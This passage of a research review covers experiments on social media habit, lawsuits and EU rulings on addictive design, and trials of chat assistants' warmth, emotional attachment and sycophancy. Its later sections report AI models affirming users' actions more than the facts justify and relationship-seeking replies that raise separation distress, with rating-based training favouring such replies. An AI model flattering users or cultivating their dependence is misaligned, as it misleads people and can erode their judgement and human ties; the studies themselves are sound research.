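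Using their model, the researchers estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. This is the difference between how much people use social media and how much they would if temptation never pulled them away from their plans, and it includes use from habits that past temptation built. The estimate depends on the model, so it is less certain than the drop in minutes, and it comes from volunteers during the first year of the pandemic. TikTok was not among the apps. The figure also combines all causes of overuse, including those that don't involve optimization, since people can overuse a web browser too. The experiment didn't vary how any feed ranked its items, so it can't isolate the effect of ranking.

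Participants also believed the treatments had helped them. According to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real*, they reported being less likely to lose sleep, procrastinate with their phones or use them as a distraction from anxiety.

### Paying people to quit

Other experiments have paid people to leave a platform altogether for a few weeks. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users and paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, and people spent some of it watching television alone and some of it with friends and family. They knew less about the news and became less polarized on political issues. Their subjective well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile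 to about the 54th. Several weeks after they were free to return, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the control group.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) reports two much larger experiments, with about 35,000 people, before the 2020 election. Some participants left one of the platforms for six weeks and others for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and 0.041 for those who left Instagram. Detecting an effect of 0.06 takes more than 4,000 people per group, so most smaller studies of quitting could not have shown whether an effect of this size exists.

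Neither effect is large, although, as with political attitudes, the average can be small even when the effects on a minority are large. Participants also knew they had quit, and those who expected to feel better may have reported that they did. Quitting might also benefit one person, whose friends stay on the platform, less than it would benefit a whole group that quit together.

Deactivation removes the ranking, the friends' photographs, the advertising and the event invitations all at once. It can therefore test whether people are better off without the product, but not whether a myopic objective made the product worse. The drop in use afterwards fits habit formation, and since nobody was paying these people any longer, it also suggests that many preferred their new pattern. But this raises Carroll and colleagues' problem again, because the person who prefers less Facebook after a month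 away isn't quite the person who was using it before.

### Switching off autoplay and notifications

Experiments on single features test the disputed design choices more directly, but they are much smaller. Schaffner and colleagues, in *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, studied 76 American Netflix users and found that turning autoplay off significantly reduced both daily viewing and session length. Participants disagreed about whether autoplay's convenience was worth the extra viewing. A simple comparison of two groups of 38 can reliably detect only effects of about 0.64 standard deviations or larger, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. Findings from a subscription service with long programmes may also not apply well to a feed of short clips.

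Fitz and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, randomly assigned 237 people to receive notifications as usual, in three batches a day, or not at all. People who got batches felt more attentive, in a better mood and more in control of their phones than people who got notifications as usual. People who got none had few of these benefits, and became more anxious and more afraid of missing out. Removing a cue therefore doesn't necessarily remove the habit of checking, and a designer who removed notifications entirely could make some users feel worse, at least for a while.

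### The case against calling it addiction

In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. Differences in technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. This association could understate or overstate the causal effect. But given this and the deactivation results, it is hard to argue that social media badly harms the average user.

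In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, a psychologist who studies habits, argue that most heavy social media use is habit rather than addiction. About 2% of the adult Instagram users in their American sample had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction, while about 18% thought of themselves as at least somewhat addicted. Anderson and Wood also argue that people who call their use addiction feel less able to control it. If that is right, warnings about addictive feeds may cause some of the helplessness they warn of.

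The economic evidence can't settle this disagreement, because Allcott, Gentzkow and Song use "addiction" to mean habit formation combined with self-control problems, a definition that many people without a disorder would meet. They estimate that self-control problems explain 31% of use, which implies that people would choose the other 69% even without temptation. Some heavy users may therefore endorse the time they spend. A migrant who spends three hours a day on video calls and family groups, for example, might score high on any measure of use without wanting to cut back.

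Even with small average effects and a low rate of disorder, a great many people could be spending half an hour a day in a way they regret. A company that measures only engagement can't distinguish that half hour from the migrant's three hours.

### What the American trials have decided

Thousands of people, school districts and governments in the United States are suing social media companies over designs that they say hook children. The first trial ended in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). Meta appealed in July, challenging the jury's finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). YouTube has also appealed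 (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

A civil jury decides what is more likely than not about one plaintiff, so the verdict establishes, unless a higher court overturns it, that these companies were negligent towards this woman. It does not show how often such harm happens, and it cannot separate the effect of ranking from the effects of autoplay or other users' posts. The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people.

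The next test case in Los Angeles settled before a second jury could decide whether it agreed with the first. Two plaintiffs, aged 16 and 18, said they had started using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other platforms at about 9, and blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive habits. All four companies settled. Snap was the last, on 2 November during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

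Meta had already settled with nearly every US state and territory in August and agreed to change Instagram and Facebook. The Korea Times puts the sum at up to $18 billion, while Kanefield, Kron and Craghan (2026), in *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance*, put it at $17.1 billion. Meta will withhold $5.3 billion of this unless TikTok and YouTube reach similar agreements, according to Morris in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. A settlement leaves the states' factual claims undecided, and its size reflects the cost and risk of losing.

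TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* notes that Meta has been accused of concealing internal research on harm. The best-known example is Project Mercury, a 2020 deactivation experiment. Reuters reported in November 2025 that, according to filings in the federal litigation, Meta found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then abandoned the work and kept the result to itself. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. The reported effect is in the same direction as in published experiments, so the more important allegation is that Meta concealed it.

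In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a case over what the company had told Facebook users about data privacy and hate speech, not over addictive design.

Claims by schools have had less success. In November, a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims from four school districts (Curley, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*, 2026). Later that month, an Orange County district sued Meta, Snap, Google and TikTok's owner ByteDance under a 1970 law against organized crime, accusing them of running a joint criminal enterprise to maximize young people's engagement. Nobody has proved these accusations in court (Infobae, *Un distrito escolar de California demandó a Meta, Snap, TikTok y Google*, 2026).

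Rhode Island sued TikTok in the same week, citing a rise in the share of high school students reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness, from 25.8% in 2013 to 35.9% in 2023. IBTimes UK's *TikTok Faces New Child Safety Lawsuit Over Allegedly Addictive Features* (2026) points out that these figures don't show that TikTok caused the increase. Much else happened to teenagers in that decade, including a pandemic.

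### The European Commission's cases

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission, which enforces the law against these platforms, can therefore act without proving that a feature harmed a particular person. In February 2026, the Commission set out its case against TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalized recommendations in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). It faulted TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026).

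The European Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook in July. Its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) argues that Meta's time-management tools are easy to dismiss and don't meaningfully reduce use. This is compatible with the success of limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment, because participants there usually couldn't lift a limit at once. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommendations less dependent on engagement.

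In November, the Commission made a further finding against TikTok, about the score it uses to rank videos. The Commission argues that the "For You" feed leads people who linger on videos about sadness or body image into a stream of similar ones. According to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, the "Not interested" button may fail to stop this because the algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch than to their request to see less. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal and to rely more on stated preferences. If it succeeds, a regulator will have changed the objective of a major feed, including for users who have no compulsive habit. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* quotes TikTok's reply that the Commission's statements are "fundamentally inaccurate".

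All these findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them before the Commission decides. The Commission says it examined internal documents and the scientific literature and interviewed experts. Its announcements give no effect sizes for the claim that scrolling puts the brain into "autopilot mode", so they add little to the experiments as evidence of harm. They are better evidence about the companies' precautions, though even there the legal basis is open to dispute. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the basis of the Meta decision "contestable".

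By early December 2026, the European Commission had made 20 preliminary findings under the Digital Services Act and fined Temu, AliExpress and X. Its addictive-design case against Meta was still open, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a confirmed breach, but Meta could also end the case by promising changes, as it did that month in a separate case about reporting illegal content. In September, a Commission spokesperson told reporters that Meta and TikTok had offered nothing satisfactory (Eunews, 2026).

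California has gone further than the courts or the Commission. Its law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, bars platforms from giving children under 16 certain features, including personalized feeds. Atkins (2026), in *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits*, reports that Meta, TikTok and Google have sued to stop it and that the state refused in early December to delay enforcement. If the law survives, researchers could test how personalized feeds affect habits by comparing teenagers just below the age limit with those just above it, without anyone having to quit the platform.

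## Month-long trials of chat assistants and emotional attachment

The experiments on feeds measured habit mostly in minutes of use. People can also become attached to a chat assistant, because it answers them, asks about their day and may remember what they told it last week. If raters prefer warm replies, training on their ratings makes assistants warmer, and someone who talks to a warm assistant every day may come to want its company. Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of a representative sample of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

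Two large trials have followed people through about a month of daily conversations. One varied how warm the assistant was, and the other varied what people talked about.

### Setting an assistant's warmth

Psychologists distinguish *liking* something (the pleasure it gives) from *wanting* it (the urge to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette he hardly enjoys. A rating given after one conversation measures liking at best. Kirk and colleagues wanted to track both over four weeks, so they needed an assistant whose warmth they could set precisely.

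The researchers used a *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to a language model's internal signals as it runs. They generated about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a reply that seeks a relationship with one that avoids it. The relationship-seeking replies joked, claimed feelings or experiences, or showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers then searched for the vector that makes such replies more likely when added and less likely when subtracted. A multiplier, λ, sets the vector's strength. At λ = 1 the model is at its warmest in the trial, at −1 it is cold and formal, and at 0 it behaves as usual.

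A written instruction to "be warm" would have been simpler, but users can override it. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models with only written instructions moved by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while a strongly steered model moved by less than 0.25. The steering vector also made the model much more inclined to agree with users, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

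The main study enrolled 2,028 adults and randomly assigned about 400 to each of five settings of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1). Participants talked to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 finished. The researchers also randomly chose whether each person discussed their own emotional life or UK policy, and whether the model received notes on earlier conversations. A separate study gave 1,506 people a single session and surveyed them again about a month later. Unless stated otherwise, the results below compare the two warm settings with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

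### Appeal that fades with use

After the first conversation, people rated the warm assistants 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm assistants and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. At that rate, the gap would have closed after about six weeks, but the trial lasted only four. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between warm and cold assistants throughout, so people seem to have got used to the warmth rather than discovered that the warm assistants gave worse answers.

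Kirk and colleagues infer that the single-interaction ratings used in training systematically overstate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. Their data support this in that the preference for warm assistants shrank over time, but it did not reverse, and people still found these assistants more engaging after twenty sessions. A developer who chose between assistants based only on ratings from the fourth week would still choose a warm one.

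The overstatement matters when a developer weighs warmth against something else. Suppose a company decides that the side effects of a warm manner are as bad as losing 6 points of engagingness. Based on first-day ratings, warmth has a net benefit of 11 − 6 = 5 points, but based on ratings from the end of the month, it has a net loss of 2.

People found λ = 0.5 the most appealing setting and liked the warmer λ = 1 less. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 corresponded to a λ of about 0.28, so ordinary assistants have been moving towards the most appealing setting. Selection by ratings would produce this trend, but so would a deliberate decision to make products friendlier.

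### Attachment over four weeks

Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, a measure the researchers call *separation distress*. Over the month, people with warm assistants scored 6 points higher than people with cold ones. Distress rose by about 1.9 points a week across all groups, and a little faster with warmer settings. In the fitted trend, the gap between warm and cold grew from roughly 5 points in the first week to roughly 7 in the last.

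Most of the general rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the assistant for good. The survey question means something different then, because the conversations really are over. Some of the rise may be ordinary sadness at an ending, or regret at losing a paid daily routine, and a longer trial might have recorded the jump later. Meanwhile, people's sense that the assistant understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, and fell faster with the warmer settings. Kirk and colleagues would expect the bond in a healthy friendship to deepen as the novelty wears off.

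The researchers also included a test that didn't rely on self-reports. At the end of the study, participants could leave immediately or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye to the assistant. Overall, 44% stayed. The odds of staying were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, but this comparison is weak because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies. People who sign up for a month of daily conversations may already be fonder of AI.

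Participants also rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. After a month, people with warm assistants scored 5.8 points higher than people with cold ones, after adjusting for their initial answers. Those who discussed emotional topics scored 7.5 points higher than those who discussed policy. In the single-session study, neither difference was detectable a month later. These comparisons, randomized within each study, are the best evidence here that repeated conversations change what people want. The wish for future companionship also peaked at λ = 0.5, so a developer who optimized for people's wish to come back instead of first-day ratings would end up with much the same assistant.

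People with warm assistants also saw them as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points, one of the largest effects in the trial. They became 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems in general are really conscious. A single session did not have this effect. The view of the assistant as a friend formed within the first week and then stayed the same, so daily use does not make every effect grow.

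### "Number needed to harm"

Kirk and colleagues fitted a trend for each person to look for individuals whose wanting and liking had diverged. They measured liking by ratings of likeability and engagingness, and wanting by separation distress.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers see signals of dependency in the 23% of people who wanted the assistant more while liking it less. That figure is less striking given that liking fell for about 41% of people and wanting rose for about 68%. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of people (0.41 × 0.68) would show both by chance. The actual share is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together. The classification also uses only the direction of each trend, so a person whose distress barely rose counts the same as one whose distress rose sharply.

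The comparison between groups is more informative. Epidemiologists use the *number needed to harm* for the number of people who must meet a risk before one more of them is affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (rate with the risk − rate without it)

There was one more case for every 23 people with warm assistants than with cold ones. That is a difference of 4.3 percentage points, which, together with the paper's odds ratio, implies rates of about 25% with warm assistants and 21% with cold ones. The difference between emotional and policy topics was also one case for every 23 people. People who had both a warm assistant and emotional topics had one more case for every 11 people than those who had neither, which implies rates of about 27% and 18%.

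In this measure, "harm" means showing the pattern in the table. Nobody diagnosed these people with anything, and they may not have noticed a problem. The pattern can also arise without a process of dependence. Warm assistants started with higher ratings, which left more room for a drop, and distress rose for most people whatever their assistant was like. Fading novelty alone would therefore put more users of warm assistants in the cell counted as harm. A trial that measured how often people came back unpaid would be a better test of wanting.

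### No gain in well-being

The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Over the month, warm assistants made no detectable difference to either. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out an average effect as large as the 0.06 that people gained by leaving Facebook for six weeks. Warm assistants slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this benefit also shrank over the weeks.

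After a month, people who had discussed their own emotional lives had slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations may not have harmed them, because their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had a single session, while the policy group's was better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations took up time that people could have spent on something more beneficial. This suggestion depends on the non-randomized comparison between the studies, and the size of the policy group's gain is unclear. The paper reports an estimate of 0.09 with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.25, but an estimate normally lies near the middle of its interval.

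### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

The other trial used GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and researchers at OpenAI helped run it. Its 981 participants agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), non-personal topics (such as how history shaped modern technology) or any topic they chose, and to use either text or one of two voices.

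Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report that the share of participants who would choose AI for talking about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9% across the whole trial, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Participants could choose both, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Nearly all of the change came from two of the three topic groups.

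| Assigned topic | Chose AI: before and after | Chose a human: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so the overall rise could partly reflect the season, the news, or a month of answering questions about chatbots. Comparing the three topic groups removes much of this doubt, because they all took part during the same weeks. Compared with the non-personal group, the personal group moved 12.8 points further towards AI and 8.8 points further away from humans.

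Before any conversations, however, 31.6% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the three groups were about the same size, random assignment would produce a gap this wide less than one time in a hundred. Loss of participants after enrolment may have caused it. The analysis includes 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly because many skipped daily tasks or surveys. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to give up if they had personal topics. Shi and colleagues adjust for each person's initial preference and still find a clear difference between the groups, but their analysis excludes everyone who dropped out.

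The free-choice group is the closest to ordinary use. Only about 10% of its conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group, yet it shifted almost as far towards AI. A few such conversations may be enough to cause the shift, or people who choose when to confide may be more affected. People who received more replies that validated their feelings were also more likely to choose AI at the end. The replies may not have caused this, since people who were warming to confiding in an AI may have prompted more of them.

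### Loneliness and dependence in the same trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report on the same 981 people's loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. At the end of the month, participants were slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. Both regression coefficients were −0.02, which is tiny on scales of 1 to 4 for loneliness and 0 to 5 for socializing. The study had no AI-free comparison group, so the researchers can't say whether ChatGPT caused either change.

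The heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent and more compulsive in their use, and they saw less of other people. But participants chose how long to use the assistant beyond five minutes, so the loneliness may have come first.

In the March 2025 version of the paper, people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, but the advantage shrank or reversed among heavy users. These figures adjust for the time each person spent, which the voice itself affected. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text, so someone who spent six minutes a day was typical in the expressive voice group but unusually keen in the text group. Comparing people who spent the same amount of time therefore gives up some of the protection that random assignment provides.

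Compared with the free-choice group, people given personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Yet they moved the most towards choosing AI for personal matters. Fang and colleagues measured dependence as distress at separation and a need for the chatbot. Someone can come to see AI as a sensible place to take a problem without feeling either, so the dependence scale alone would have missed the change in preference. The researchers also took their baseline for dependence after the first week of use, so the scale can't show any attachment that formed in the first few days.

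Participants used the assistant for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required five, and this changed little over the four weeks. If the assistant were strongly habit-forming, use should have risen further above the minimum. The lack of growth is some evidence against rapid habit formation in the average user, although the required five minutes may already have been as much as people wanted.

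A smaller trial did have a comparison group without a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day experiment in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion every day or played word games. The researchers found no overall effect of the companion on loneliness or on people's relationships. With about 90 people per group, they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, far larger than those in the bigger trials.

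### Five minutes with a stranger or an AI

Shi and colleagues also directly compared talking with an AI to talking with a person in two short experiments. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute typed conversation with one or the other, regardless of their preference, and told them which it was. One experiment used GPT-4o and the other used Claude Opus 4.6, a model from 2026. The main analysis covers 944 people.

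Afterwards, participants said whether they would choose an AI companion or a human stranger next time. Of those who had just talked to an AI, 70.1% chose the AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues call this *path dependence*, meaning that earlier experiences influence later choices, and emphasize that contact with AI makes people more willing to choose it again.

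The published counts suggest a different emphasis, because most of the gap between the groups comes from people who came to prefer humans after talking to a stranger. Before the conversation, 67.7% of the people who went on to talk to an AI already wanted one, as did 62.2% of those who went on to talk to a person. Afterward, that share was about 2 points higher in the AI group and about 17 points lower in the human group. The questions before and after were worded slightly differently, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between 2 and 17 is large.

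This may be because of what people learned from the conversations. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to a stranger found humans 1.2 points less judgmental than they had expected, while those who talked to an AI found it 1.1 points more supportive than they had expected. Somebody who always takes a problem to an assistant will keep updating their view of the assistant and never find out that people are less judgmental than they feared. That could make small shifts accumulate, though neither experiment lasted long enough to show it. This explanation also supports Shi and colleagues' proposal that assistants encourage people to contact other humans when a conversation turns emotional.

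People rated the AI conversations above the human ones only if they had chosen to talk to an AI. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not the person had wanted an AI, so the difference seems to have been in how people received them. Companies collect user ratings largely from people who chose their product, so those ratings may overstate how well it suits people who turned to it because no one else was available.

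### Which links the trials test

Of the four links in the harm claim, the trials best support the claim that the assistant's behaviour changes users. The researchers randomly assigned warmth and personal topics, and both changed what people reported wanting. But the evidence is mostly survey answers, and nobody checked whether participants later confided in AI more often or called their friends less.

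The trials do not test whether training on ratings selects the behaviour, because Kirk and colleagues set the warmth by hand and the ChatGPT trial had no differently trained version for comparison. Participants rated warmth higher on the first day, which shows only that a reward model could learn to favour it.

The trials only partly test whether the change accumulates. Some effects grew over the month and others settled within a week, and neither team reports following people after the daily conversations ended. A wish for AI company would be a minor effect if it disappeared two weeks later, but it would matter much more if it persisted and led people to an even warmer product. The models were also older than those people use now, and researchers prescribed the daily use. Results from people paid to chat for a few minutes a day may not apply well to people who choose to talk to an assistant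 for hours, and researchers have to look for such people in usage logs.

It is also untested whether users would reject the change. Warmth did not measurably harm well-being on average, and 93% of participants in the British study said they enjoyed taking part. Neither team reports asking whether participants were glad to have become more willing to confide in an AI, or whether they would have agreed to it beforehand. A widower with few friends and a teenager who has stopped calling her friends might give the same answer on day 28, and only the teenager might later change her mind.

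## Experiments on flattery, advice and judgement

The steering that made Kirk and colleagues' assistants warmer also made them agree with users more, and agreement may have its own effects on people. *Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the facts justify. In the simplest case, the model accepts a false statement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, study a broader kind, in which the model affirms the user's actions or self-image. For example, if a man writes that he thinks he did something wrong and the assistant replies that he did what was right for him, it flatters him even though it contradicts him.

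Cheng and colleagues compared the replies of 11 models, including GPT-4o, with advice from people. The models affirmed what the user had done 49% more often. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had voted against the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The human figure is 0% because of how the posts were chosen, so the 51% measures how often models disagree with one online community's verdict. The pattern held when the researchers used other people's judgements instead.

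### Why ratings of single replies favour agreement

A reward model learns even its raters' slight preferences. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a reply that takes the user's side to an equally useful one that doesn't. The reward model then scores the flattering reply about 0.2 higher, by the formula given earlier. Training pushes the assistant towards such replies whenever somebody describes a quarrel, and the other person in the quarrel doesn't rate them.

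People do seem to prefer affirming replies. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, trusted the affirming assistant more, and were about 13% more inclined to return to it.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked 500 people to discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled assistants, one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Each conversation had only three exchanges, so their choices resemble the brief judgements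 that developers collect for training. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users pick an assistant's style is unlikely to solve the problem.

### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of such replies in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with an assistant that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. Those with the affirming assistant rated themselves 1.0 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.5 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

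In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a stranger's quarrel and read a single reply. The differences were larger, at 1.5 to 2 points for how strongly people believed they were in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for their willingness to repair the relationship. People then wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel, and 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirming ones. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but the reply influenced them just as much.

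These experiments had no neutral assistant, so the gap could come partly from affirmation making people stubborn and partly from disapproval making them contrite. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out a neutral assistant because people often read supposedly neutral replies as approval. It is also unclear whether the live-chat participants were mistaken. The imagined quarrels came from posts whose writers had lost the vote, but the live experiment deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been right.

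The affirming replies mentioned the other person less often, which may explain part of the effect. The experiments measured only intentions and letters produced within minutes, not whether people later apologized to their actual friends or relatives.

### Why agreement raises confidence

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that an assistant's agreement can mislead even someone who reasons well from evidence, if they don't realize how the assistant chose its response. Suppose a woman thinks her sister is equally likely to be avoiding her or busy. If her sister is avoiding her, she will certainly leave a message unanswered, and if she is busy, there is a 50% chance she will. After one unanswered message, the woman should think it 67% likely that her sister is avoiding her, and after three, 89%.

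Suppose that an assistant searches years of messages and picks out three unanswered ones because they fit her suspicion. It could have found three whether or not her suspicion was correct, so they are not evidence either way, and she should stay at 50%. If she treats them as a fair sample, she will reach 89%.

In the accompanying experiment, people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. The default behaviour of a popular chatbot had much the same effect as giving people only confirming examples. Their confidence rose, but they came no closer to the truth. Each further conversation could add confidence in the same way. The experiment covered a single task, so it doesn't show whether this happens over weeks, when people might also hear from friends or family.

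### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues tested repeated exposure directly. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no AI. Participants with an assistant held twelve conversations over three weeks. They chose from topics in which the user is considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where flattery is most likely to matter. All three assistants ran on GPT-4o. A second pass of the model removed any remaining validating language from the neutral assistant's replies, so the trial could separate the effect of affirmation from that of disapproval.

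Every week, participants rated on a seven-point scale how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assistant and from the people close to them. Their preference for people was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted, with little sign that it grew with use.

People who used the sycophantic assistant were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they did not spend less time with others. The difference in satisfaction, 0.20 standard deviations, would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Ibrahim and colleagues think that an assistant's effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends. In support of this, people in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by humans than by the assistant,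 compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group.

The finding that human interaction comes to feel more effortful is from a separate study of one conversation, although the paper's full title describes this as happening "over time". In the study, 592 people discussed a problem with a sycophantic or neutral assistant, then imagined raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who used the sycophantic assistant expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (0.18 standard deviations) and felt less need to talk about the problem further (0.26 standard deviations). It's unknown whether that expectation lasts until the next real conversation or persists after it.

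In the three-week trial, the sycophantic assistant did not detectably change how well people felt other humans understood them, how humble they were about their own opinions, or whether they rated themselves above the average person. These were three of the trial's four main outcomes, and the fourth was the preference for advice. People felt better after talking to the sycophantic assistant than to the others, but their emotional well-being did not differ between the assistants. In another study of 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more.

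The effect on satisfaction was small, and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory, so the result needs repeating. The trial also cannot establish whether flattery lowered satisfaction or the neutral assistant raised it, because participants answered the satisfaction question in the weekly surveys, and the group without AI completed only the first and last of these.

People did feel better understood by their assistant as the sessions went on, and the feeling rose faster with the sycophantic version, although neither version remembered earlier conversations. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the same feeling faded over the month, and faded faster with warmer assistants. Kirk's team varied warmth and Ibrahim's varied sycophancy, and an assistant can be chatty and affectionate without endorsing what a person plans to do. Kirk's participants also discussed assigned subjects, half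 of them policy, while Ibrahim's chose among personal ones. The effect of being agreed with about one's own problems may wear off more slowly than the effect of friendly chat.

### Five days of advice, personalized or not

An assistant that knows a person's history could flatter them more precisely or seem more like a friend. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a five-day trial with 992 people to test whether such personalization changes them. One assistant kept nothing between sessions, another received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long survey the participant had filled in beforehand.

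Repeated use affected people more than personalization did. Ratings of closeness to the assistant rose by about 0.15 points per session in all three groups, or 0.6 points from the first day to the last. Averaged over the study, closeness was 4.16 without personalization, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile. These differences were too small to distinguish from chance. People also found every assistant increasingly competent and useful, and became more willing to act on its advice. Personalization had no detectable effect on regret about sharing information or on the number of impossible suggestions people accepted.

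Personalization did have some effects, not all of them expected. On the first day, people with personalized assistants were less willing to take the assistant's advice than people without personalization, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant that seems to know too much too soon puts people off. The memory group's assistant had no earlier conversations to draw on that day, so its different instructions may be the cause instead. The profile group's willingness then rose by 0.05 points more per session than that of people without personalization, which would close about half of the gap over the remaining four sessions.

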